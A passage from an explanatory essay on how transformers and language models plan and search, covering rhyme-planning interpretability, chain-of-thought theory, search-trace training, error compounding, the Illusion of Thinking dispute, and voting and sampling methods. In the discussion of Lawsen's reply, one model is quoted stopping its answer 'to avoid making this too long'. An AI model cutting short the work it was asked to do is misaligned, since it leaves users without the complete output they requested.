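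A newer Leela network can miss even a mate in one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. The paper traces the error to the network giving too much weight to a defensive consideration, and also finds that the network processes different candidate moves largely in parallel. Such errors are rare, but a program that tried every legal move would always find a mate in one.

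### Rhymes and final answers in language models

Language models can also represent something they will write later, though they don't learn from a chess engine's evaluations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

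Interventions showed that the model used them. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", though the line no longer rhymed. The words leading up to the ending also changed, so the model had been writing towards a word it had already selected.

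Claude was trained on text and then with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show that prediction alone produced this ability. But training on ordinary text favors it, because a poet with a rhyme in mind chooses the earlier words to suit it, and a model that can guess the rhyme will predict those words better. As in Leela, there was more than one candidate, but finding them took only an association with the sound of "grab it". Planning a few words ahead in this way is much easier than finding a solution among many long paths.

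Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found much less foresight when models had to solve problems. They used Qwen3-32B, which its developers had trained first on text and then to reason in writing, and a smaller Qwen model that they themselves trained further on the test problems by reinforcement learning. While the models wrote out their reasoning on 12 kinds of task, the researchers used probes to try to predict the final answer from the hidden states, the activations at each token.

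In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. While the smaller model was counting, the probe's accuracy stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. It rose above 90 percent only after the model had counted the last digit. In another task, the model had to decide whether a path joined two points, and the probe could predict the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle. On easier tasks, the probes could sometimes roughly predict the answer early on, but Xu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to pattern matching rather than a precise plan. They conclude that hidden states mostly support the next step.

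A probe can miss information stored in a form it can't read, so these results don't prove that the models had no plan. They also don't conflict with the experiment on rhymes, because a model is free to choose a rhyme before working out the words that lead to it. The answer to a counting problem depends on every digit, so a model could have the answer at the start only by doing the whole count internally. It doesn't need to do that when it counts in writing, because it can work out each total from the one it just wrote.

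## Search written out step by step in text

A model can search by using text as working memory. It tries a step, writes down the result, and reads it when deciding what to try next. Writing also lets it take more consecutive steps than it has layers, because the token that comes out of the top layer in one forward pass goes into the bottom layer in the next. A network with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 32,000 layers in sequence. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. Later passes can also read the activations at earlier positions, but each layer can use only what lower layers computed there.

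### What more steps make possible

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked which problems a transformer can solve if it writes t tokens before it answers a question of n tokens. They compared it with a Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. Up to constant factors, they proved that

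TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

Here CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written tokens. TIME(t) is the set a Turing machine can solve in t steps, and SPACE(s) is the set it can solve with s cells of tape. Transformers that write t tokens can therefore solve any problem a Turing machine can solve in t steps, but none that requires much more than t + log n cells of tape.

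The first half of the result uses a construction in which each token records one step of the machine: its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The next pass adds up the moves to find the machine's place on the tape, then looks back for what the machine last wrote there. The hard part is comparing places, because attention computes averages. A total of x becomes x/i at position i in the text, so the same place on the tape has different values at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with the network's normalization step, which rescales its inputs to a standard length. It can turn x/i and 1/i into a vector that depends only on x, and two such vectors match exactly only if the places are the same.

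Writing out a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. Under standard conjectures, the transformer still can't decide whether a route exists in a graph with one-way links, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which so few steps help. With a number of steps proportional to n, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. One such task is tracking five objects through a series of shuffles. In a single pass, a longer series required more layers, but a transformer that writes out its steps only has to write down the new arrangement after each shuffle. A number of steps proportional to n² is enough to solve the route problem. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in n, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* adds that they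 can simulate every Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, under somewhat idealized assumptions about attention, but they do not show whether training finds them. Writing out the steps also doesn't make the search space smaller. If a search has to visit a billion states, the model has to write about all of them, unless it can predict which ones to skip.

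### A search trace as training text

Anyone can record a search as text, dead ends included. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* prints such a record for the puzzle of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. In shortened form it runs:

```
Target 10. Numbers 2, 3, 5.
2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10.
    3 + 10 = 13, wrong.
    10 − 3 = 7, wrong.
Back to 2, 3, 5.
2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6.
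    5 + 6 = 11, wrong.
    6 − 5 = 1, wrong.
Back to 2, 3, 5.
2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5.
    5 + 5 = 10, solved.
```

The search skips 3 × 10 = 30 because its heuristic rejects results too far from the target.

Each line follows from the lines above it by a small calculation. To predict "Back to 2, 3, 5", a model has to determine that 7 isn't 10 and that no options are left. To predict the next attempt, it has to check which attempts are already in the trace. A model that predicts such text well is carrying out the search. The clean solution, "2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10", is shorter but harder to predict, since the text before it doesn't show why 2 + 3 comes first. As with the first node in the star-graph task, the model has to find that step in one pass.

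Gandhi and colleagues point out that most training text records the outcome of a decision but not the process. Solutions in such text seem to come out right the first time, so a model trained on it gets few examples of someone noticing a dead end and going back.

### Stream of Search

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether adding the dead ends helps by training two transformers from scratch, each with 250 million parameters, on 500,000 Countdown puzzles with four numbers. One was trained to predict clean solutions, and the other to predict search traces from 12 simple search programs with different strategies and heuristics. Only about 57 percent of the traces reached the target, so the second model's training data contained about 285,000 solutions, compared with 500,000 for the first. On new puzzles, the model trained on traces solved 51.27 percent, and the model trained on clean solutions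 solved 25.73 percent.

The model did slightly worse than the search programs it learned from, but those programs have exact arithmetic and a reliable list of states, whereas the model has to produce both as text. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace, and errors in under 1 percent of its state explorations. Its choice of states correlated most strongly with one depth-first strategy, but only at 0.57, so it wasn't simply copying one program.

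Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further, favouring its own traces that reached the target. Afterwards it solved about 36 percent of 10,000 training puzzles on which the original search had failed. Each training puzzle came with a trace from only one of the 12 search programs, so another program might have solved it. On 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 programs had solved, the model solved only about 4 percent.

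The comparison between the two models also ignores how much computation each one uses. A trace may run to 4,096 tokens, enough for dozens of clean solutions. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models and gave both the same amount of computation. The model trained on clean solutions used it to make many independent attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. This model now did better than the backtracking model on Countdown, but worse on hard Sudoku puzzles, which had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

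Part of the explanation is that a model trained on traces learns their flaws. On Countdown, the backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the depth-first program that had produced its training data. Making the model larger didn't help, because it was already close to the 57 percent that the program achieved. The other model had never seen a search and found its own shortcuts, solving most puzzles in fewer than ten attempts. Qin and colleagues also shortened the traces by leaving out one intermediate step, which the model then had to work out internally. With this change, the backtracking model did as well as the other one. Writing out every step had apparently kept it from doing as much as it could in a single pass.

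Qin and colleagues attribute the opposite result on Sudoku to the depth of the search tree. A Countdown game with four numbers takes three steps, so starting again loses little work. A Sudoku with 61 empty cells takes 61 correct entries, and a model that can undo a wrong entry keeps the rest of its work.

### Searchformer

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, wrote out runs of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, as sequences of tokens. A\* keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored. At each step, it explores the state with the lowest sum of the cost of getting there and a heuristic estimate of the remaining distance. Each sequence recorded every state when it entered the list and again when A\* explored it, with both numbers attached, and ended with the final plan.

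In mazes, the transformers followed the algorithm closely. For more than 90 percent of test mazes, they wrote traces thousands of tokens long with no wrong tokens. They also needed much less data than models that learned to write only the plan, and their accuracy fell less as the mazes grew.

The researchers then used Sokoban puzzles with two boxes on a seven-by-seven grid. Here the A* program broke ties at random, so a model trained on its runs could produce different searches for the same puzzle. For each training puzzle, they drew 32 searches from the model, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model on those. Three rounds of this produced Searchformer, which found an optimal plan for 93.7 percent of 200 unseen puzzles. On these, its searches were on average 26.8 percent shorter than those of A*. Imitating A* alone did not produce this gain, because selecting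 the searches also required checking each plan.

The case for written search over direct prediction is weaker than Searchformer's score of 93.7 percent suggests. That score is the share of puzzles for which at least one of 64 attempts contained an optimal plan. By the same measure, a model that also had 45 million parameters but wrote only plans scored 86.8 percent, and a plan-only model with 757 million scored 92.2 percent. The larger model's score is within the margin of error of Searchformer's, and it had learned to predict what a search would find nearly as well, using far less text.

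The length of the traces is the main practical obstacle. Some Sokoban traces ran to almost 100,000 tokens, and the researchers dropped all those over 10,000. Gandhi and colleagues used problems with only four numbers for the same reason, since traces for five numbers can reach 60,000 tokens.

### A depth-first search in two layers

These experiments show that training can produce written search, but they don't show what the network computes to do it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives an explicit construction for depth-first search in graphs with one-way links, which may contain loops and dead ends. The search moves to an unvisited node whenever the current node links to one, and otherwise goes back to the node it came from.

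Two layers are enough. The first copies information from each token to the next, so that one position holds a complete link, such as 3→9, and each position in the trace holds a complete move. The second layer has two parts that work side by side:

- One finds all links that start at the current node, adds a score to the nodes they lead to, and cancels the score of any node already in the trace.
- The other looks at all moves into and out of the current node. Each completed trip to a neighbour and back cancels out, which leaves only the node from which the search first arrived.

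The score for going forward is larger than the score for going back, so the model goes back only when it can't go forward. The text contains the full record of where the search has been, and the network recomputes what it needs from that record at every step.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that one layer can't do this efficiently. They measure size as the number of attention heads times their width times their numerical precision, which is roughly how much information a layer can deliver to one position. On graphs with N nodes and many links, a single layer needs a size proportional to N², while the two-layer network needs only N log N. The measure excludes parameter count and running time, which don't differ between the two designs.

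Extra layers let the network look ahead before each move. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can check whether the goal lies within

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps along a given link. That is 2 steps for three layers, 33 for eight and 129 for ten. The doubling works as in the single-pass networks that merge sets of reachable nodes, though this part of the proof lets each position read later ones as well, which ordinary language models can't do. If an unvisited neighbour passes the test, the search goes there, and otherwise it continues as before. Looking further ahead doesn't guarantee a faster search, because the test gives only a yes or no. When several neighbours pass, the network may pick one that is far from the goal.

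Ma and Sojoudi also prove that gradient training, which adjusts parameters in small steps that lower the loss, leads the second layer to this algorithm. The resulting network handles every graph of the same size, including graphs unlike those in training. They prove all their theoretical results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In an experiment with 16 nodes, they tested the network on 64,325 situations from random graphs, and it eventually chose a correct move in all of them.

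This result counters the claim that next-token prediction can't teach a network to backtrack. But the proof makes learning easier than it is in practice by fixing the first layer in advance and taking all the training data from one carefully chosen graph, with its nodes renumbered in every possible way. When Saparov and colleagues trained whole networks on written depth-first search, learning still became harder as the graphs grew.

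### Searching an unknown tree

In a maze or a Countdown puzzle, the model can see the whole problem from the start. A researcher following up ideas can't, because they have to work on each idea before they can see where it leads. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Transformers in the Dark*, using trees hidden from the model. At each step, the model chooses a node to visit, and a program reveals the nodes below it and a rough estimate of how promising it is. The model has to balance following up promising nodes against trying neglected ones.

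Transformers with a fixed number of layers can provably carry out several standard search strategies exactly. Three layers are enough for choosing the node with the best estimate, and 12 for a form of Monte Carlo tree search. In experiments, eight-layer transformers were trained from scratch on 14,000 traces of such strategies. On new trees with 126 nodes below the root, 8 goals and a limit of 50 steps, each transformer found rewards about as well as the strategy it had learned from, though for the more complicated strategies it often made different choices. The transformers also worked in conditions slightly beyond those in training, but did worse as the conditions became more different.

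A model trained on ordinary text had less of this skill. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, did no better on the hidden trees than picking nodes at random, and it did worse when it wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers also gave it a more realistic task, finding a route from one academic paper to another. Further training on search traces from a stronger model and a tree-search program raised its success rate from 26.2 to 50.0 percent. Letting an outside search program choose the next paper raised the original model's rate only to 28.6 percent. These results come from one small model from 2025, and larger ones may learn more of this skill from their usual training.

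### Whether the written search decides the answer

In Countdown, the solution is the last part of the trace, so the model must have reached it through the trace. In other tasks, the answer is separate from the reasoning, and a trace that looks like a search may have little to do with the answer. Even the Sokoban scores depended only on whether the plan was correct, regardless of what the trace before it contained.

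*Beyond Semantics* (2025) examines this with mazes and A*, because a program can check every step of an A* trace. Its models had half a billion parameters and were trained only on this material, so their training data contained nothing ambiguous. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (2025), which summarizes experiments of this kind, reports that models trained on correct traces still don't always write valid ones. It suggests that the traces may help because they give the model a consistent pattern to fit, regardless of what they mean to a reader. This is compatible with the near-perfect traces of Lehnert and colleagues, whose test mazes were of the same kind as their training mazes. A model can execute an algorithm reliably on familiar problems but produce something that only resembles the algorithm on unfamiliar ones.

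Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on models that reason in ordinary language, in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine board. This is a better test than chess because models may remember so much chess. Only 14 of the models made their full reasoning available, which gave 9,696 traces. Another model, GPT-5, turned each trace into a tree of the moves it considered. A person also made trees by hand for 140 of the traces, and they were almost the same as GPT-5's.

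Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more games at the higher of the two reasoning effort levels the researchers tested. Considering more first moves helped, but once the researchers accounted for that, looking further ahead made no detectable difference. The models rarely looked far ahead. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player), less than other researchers have estimated for people playing the same game.

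Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of the trees could explain the moves. They scored a position s with a heuristic h(s), which counts things like two or three pieces in a row and closeness to the centre. The value of a position with others below it in the tree was

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · V(best reply)

where the best reply is the one with the highest value on the model's turn and the lowest on its opponent's. If γ is 1, a move is worth whatever its deepest consequences are worth, as in a proper tree search. If γ is 0, only the position right after the move counts. The researchers fitted γ to the moves of 13 models, leaving out one with too little data, and for every one of them it came out close to zero. On turns where the two extremes predicted different moves, the shallow version alone was right 1,236 times and the full search alone 512 times.

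To test whether the text caused the choice of move, they deleted paragraphs from the traces of three models and had each model choose again. Deleting the paragraphs that announced the decision changed the move at most 2.1 percent of the time. Deleting everything else about the chosen move as well changed it in 32.0, 38.8 and 60.2 percent of cases for the three models, so the written reasoning does influence the move. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move instead had almost no effect. When they restored only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the move changed in just 2.5 to 4.5 percent of cases. Restoring the deeper analysis too lowered that rate by at most another 2.1 points.

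Chen and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the models write out deep lines and then fail to act on them. The model wrote some of the shallow paragraphs after the deeper ones, so a verdict such as "this move is safe" could already reflect the deeper analysis. The heuristic also looks ahead to some extent, since an opponent's open row of three means a loss on the next move. The maximum search depth averaged only 1.78 plies, so there was little deep search to ignore. The researchers also point out that ignoring it may be sensible if a model's picture of the board gets less reliable with every imagined move.

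The 14 models included versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, along with GPT-OSS-120B. All date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have appeared since. The analysis excludes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also played in the tournament, because their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The finding also comes from a single game.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (October 2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on a three-by-three board game. In one example, the model planned to win by forcing its opponent to reply in the centre, which an X already occupied. The paper notes that the move was still optimal. That means little, because the board had four X's and three O's, so it should have been O's turn, and under the usual rules of tic-tac-toe O loses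 on either remaining square. In a second example, the model described a board with six empty squares as having one, and again chose an optimal move. The paper infers that the model was responding to features of the prompt, and that only examining the network itself can show whether it searched.

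## Whether small errors rule out long solutions

Writing out a search makes an answer longer, and each extra token is another chance to go wrong. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this dooms language models that write one token at a time. The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces the post in which LeCun set out the argument. All possible texts form a tree that branches at every token, and the correct answers are a small part of it. If e is the probability that any given token leaves that part, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

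(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, the chance of making no errors is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens but only 0.0045 percent for 10,000. LeCun granted that training can make e smaller, but not zero. Halving e only doubles the number of tokens a model can write with the same reliability. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun proposes a design that would search among internal representations for a good answer before turning it into text.

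Training on the star graph never produced a good predictor. LeCun's argument is more general because it also applies to excellent predictors.

In the formula, the number of attempts a model needs depends only on its error rate per token, e, and the solution's length, n, and not on the size of the tree. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 possible tokens are acceptable at each point. Then only one in 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts of 10,000 tokens is correct, and picking one at random would take almost 100,000 bits of luck. A model with e = 0.001 picks an acceptable token 99.9% of the time, so it needs only 14.4 bits, or about 22,000 complete attempts on average.

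### What the formula assumes

LeCun's formula treats errors as independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to repair. In the interview, he called independence "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether these assumptions hold for real systems, especially those with a verifier.

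The assumption that errors are independent matters most when we average over many questions. Suppose a model never errs on half of them and has an error rate of 0.002 per token on the rest. Its average error rate is 0.001 per token, which would give 0.0045 percent correct 10,000-token answers if errors were independent, but it gets about 50 percent right.

Errors aren't equally likely at every token, since many tokens only copy something or complete a word. If one token in 100 carries a 0.001 risk of error and the others carry none, a 10,000-token answer is right 90 percent of the time. At the same average risk per token, though, an answer is less likely to be right if the risk is uneven. In a 1,000-token answer, a risk of 0.001 at every token gives a 37 percent chance of success, while a risk of one half at two tokens and none elsewhere gives 25 percent.

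Repair changes the result most. Suppose that after an error, each further token has a probability r of putting it right. Over a long text, errors then start about as often as they end, and the share of the time that the model spends in error settles at

e / (e + r)

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, the model is off track 9 percent of the time, whether it has written a thousand tokens or a million. This helps only if the task allows corrections, as in a chain of thought where only the final answer matters, and not if the model must print a list of moves with no mistakes.

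The main dispute in the essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* and its long discussion is whether r is large enough. The commenter Razied, who defended LeCun's argument, described a model that writes "the queen was captured" in a chess analysis when the queen is still on the board. Chess books don't contain this mistake, so the model has little to guide it afterwards. It continues as if the statement were true and drifts further from anything in its training data. Razied thought that preventing this would take an impossibly large collection of model mistakes with corrections. Another commenter answered that models already revise wrong estimates when they reason in writing, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise.

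A defender of the argument replied that even so, a typical text from the model becomes exponentially less probable, relative to typical human text, as it gets longer. That is true of any imperfect predictor, but an improbable text can be correct, as a proof written in an odd style might be. Razied's point about training data is stronger, though training on search traces that include dead ends partly answers it.

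### Step accuracy and past mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing is repaired, the longest task it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p

The chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps, so small improvements in step accuracy allow much longer solutions. For a success rate of 50 percent, a step accuracy of 99 percent allows about 69 steps, 99.9 percent allows 693, and 99.99 percent allows 6,931. Each of these gains in accuracy is less than one percentage point and makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

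They tested this on a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning in writing, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time.

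The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so the drop in accuracy wasn't just old errors carrying over. A model trained to continue text plausibly may treat a history full of mistakes as a sign that more should follow. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. This evidence suggests that errors aren't independent. Because earlier errors make later ones more likely, LeCun's conclusion looks too optimistic.

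Written reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have steered them toward correct answers instead of likely continuations. They may also work out each turn afresh, since the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the text they read.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would have made about one for every 10,000 additions.

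### The Illusion of Thinking

Much of the public argument about long solutions concerns a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
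- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On every puzzle, their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the sharp drop began at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, most models failed from three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models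 may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the tests measured something other than reasoning. Listing every move for a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 80,000 tokens, more than the models could write. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

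In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and all towers of more than 12 disks. But the collapse remained, and output limits can't explain it. Solving eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, and it collapsed slightly earlier than before.

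Success can appear to collapse as disks are added without any sudden failure of reasoning. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate of 1 percent per move would give a success rate of 73 percent with five disks, 28 percent with seven, 8 percent with eight and 0.6 percent with nine. The test at zero temperature doesn't rule this out, because a model can still give a wrong move the highest probability. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results, since Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

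### Checking and voting

If a program can check each step, the model can retry wrong steps, so errors add time but don't ruin the answer. If each attempt is correct with probability p, a step takes 1/p attempts on average, and n steps take n/p. At 70 percent accuracy, 1,000 steps take about 1,430 attempts on average, while the chance of getting them all right without checking is about 10⁻¹⁵⁵.

Voting can work even without a checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, sample answers to a single step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Take the simplest case, in which the right answer has probability p and there is one wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Any series of votes that the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong in that series gives one that the wrong answer wins,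 and the first series is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is above one half, the error per step falls exponentially as the required lead k grows. With p = 0.99, a lead of one vote leaves an error rate of 1 percent, and each additional vote divides it by about 99. A lead of 3 is enough to finish a thousand-step task without error 95 percent of the time, while a million steps require a lead of 4 and a billion require 6. Because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, the total number of votes grows as s ln s, so a task a thousand times longer needs only slightly more than a thousand times as many votes.

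Each vote has to cover a small step. If each model call produced 1,000 moves with the same accuracy per move, two calls would rarely agree, and a million-move task would cost over 10,000 times more according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

They tested the method on a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long written reasoning, included the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which went into the next call. The program required a lead of three votes and threw out any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such responses were more likely to be wrong. About one in ten responses of more than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. The system made all the moves without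 an error.

This result is a clear counterexample to the claim that a model with a small error rate can't complete a long task. The success depended on errors that differed from one attempt to the next. In two trial runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, though, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

### Steps where voting fails

Voting is much less effective when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution strategy for two of Apple's puzzles and asked for one step per call. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8 percent of the time on any step. In Checker Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most steps but were wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 with voting never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, which takes 255 moves, because the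 wrong answer kept winning on those steps however many votes were taken.

The models usually chose the right move but failed because they then copied the board incorrectly, adding or dropping a checker in a long row of identical ones. Hanoi disks are numbered, which makes them easier to copy. Different models also failed on different steps, so a vote among several models might work better.

When the model's votes on a step disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it write eight steps at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before, and counted the answers these sequences gave for the disputed step. At the hardest step, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two or three steps earlier. With this method it solved the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour in every run and the one with 17 in 80 percent of runs. For 15, this took nearly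 six times as many tokens as voting. These results are for GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Carrying out a plan and finding one

In both experiments, the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues say they studied execution and left insight, the discovery of a strategy, for future work. Voting suits execution because a fixed strategy gives each step one right answer, so correct calls agree. When the strategy is unknown, two good calls may propose different first steps and split the vote, or most calls may share the same bad idea.

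The length of a solution is also a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, however many disks there are. River Crossing is a better test of search. If its errors were independent slips, a model would have to get more than a quarter of its moves wrong to solve an 11-move puzzle less than 4 percent of the time. That error rate is too high to be carelessness, so the models in the Apple study probably didn't know how to solve the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web.

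Newer models do find plans in Blocks World. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds there and that its written reasoning grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan. In summaries of that reasoning, the model lists the blocks on top of the one it needs, then deals with them in order. This is real planning, but it is easy because simple methods quickly find nearly optimal solutions.

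*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested discovery more directly by having models work out the next term of a long, hidden logical formula from examples. The researchers always supplied the correct earlier terms, so past mistakes couldn't interfere. Both small and frontier models still found the next term less often as the number of known terms grew, until their accuracy collapsed. This happened partly because each step gets longer, as the model must first cancel the effect of every known term. The collapse did not occur when the models could write and run programs to do that work.

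The result matters for search because a search that checks each step and retries the wrong ones needs more attempts when the model is less likely to propose a correct next step. If the chance of a correct proposal stays at 10 percent, each step takes ten attempts on average. If it halves with every step, then after twenty steps the next one takes about a million times as many attempts as the first.

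## Sampling many candidates and checking them

A program can make up for a model's low chance of success by asking it many times and checking every answer. Suppose a sample is correct with probability p and the samples are independent. All N of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each sample is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.01, this is 63 percent for 100 samples and 99.3 percent for 500. Best-of-N means drawing N samples and keeping the one that a verifier scores highest. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct or rates how good it is. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the formula gives the success rate of best-of-N.

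Best-of-N returns any particular answer at most N times as often as the model would on its own, so selection adds at most log₂ N bits of information, or about 10 bits for a thousand samples and 20 for a million. Any other information needed to find the answer has to come from the model. In the example with 10²⁰ paths, a policy that gave each right step a probability of 0.7 would need about 1,250 samples on average to produce the right path.

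### How far repeated sampling goes

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early measurement of how much repeated sampling helps. One of its benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from real software projects in which automatic tests check each fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one sample per problem. With 250 samples per problem, it produced at least one correct fix for 56 percent. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent.

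If each sample had a 15.9 percent chance of solving any given problem, 20 samples would have solved 97 percent of the problems. The actual share rose much more slowly because the chances differ between problems. A model solves some problems almost every time and others once in hundreds of attempts or never, and extra samples help only with the problems in between.

Samples from one model also tend to repeat the same idea. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on competition programming problems. It solved 40.3 percent with one sample and 55.6 percent with 200. They then had the model vary its plans before writing any code. It listed a few observations about a problem, used them singly and in pairs to derive further observations, and wrote a solution in words from each combination. They also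 told it that each solution was wrong and had it write an alternative. With 200 programs written from these plans, it solved 77.0 percent.

An experiment with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, helps explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues had it write five solution sketches for each of 75 problems and 25 programs for each sketch. The success rate for a given sketch tended towards either 0 or 100 percent. If a sketch is based on a wrong idea, 25 programs written from it are little more likely to include a correct one than a single program is. The samples are therefore far from independent, and the formula for N attempts overestimates the chance of success.

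### The coverage principle

N samples are likely to include a good answer if the model gives good answers a total probability of about 1/N or more. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of this called the coverage profile. Let π(y | x) be the probability of answer y to question x in the training data, and π̂(y | x) the probability that the model gives it. For questions and answers drawn from the data,

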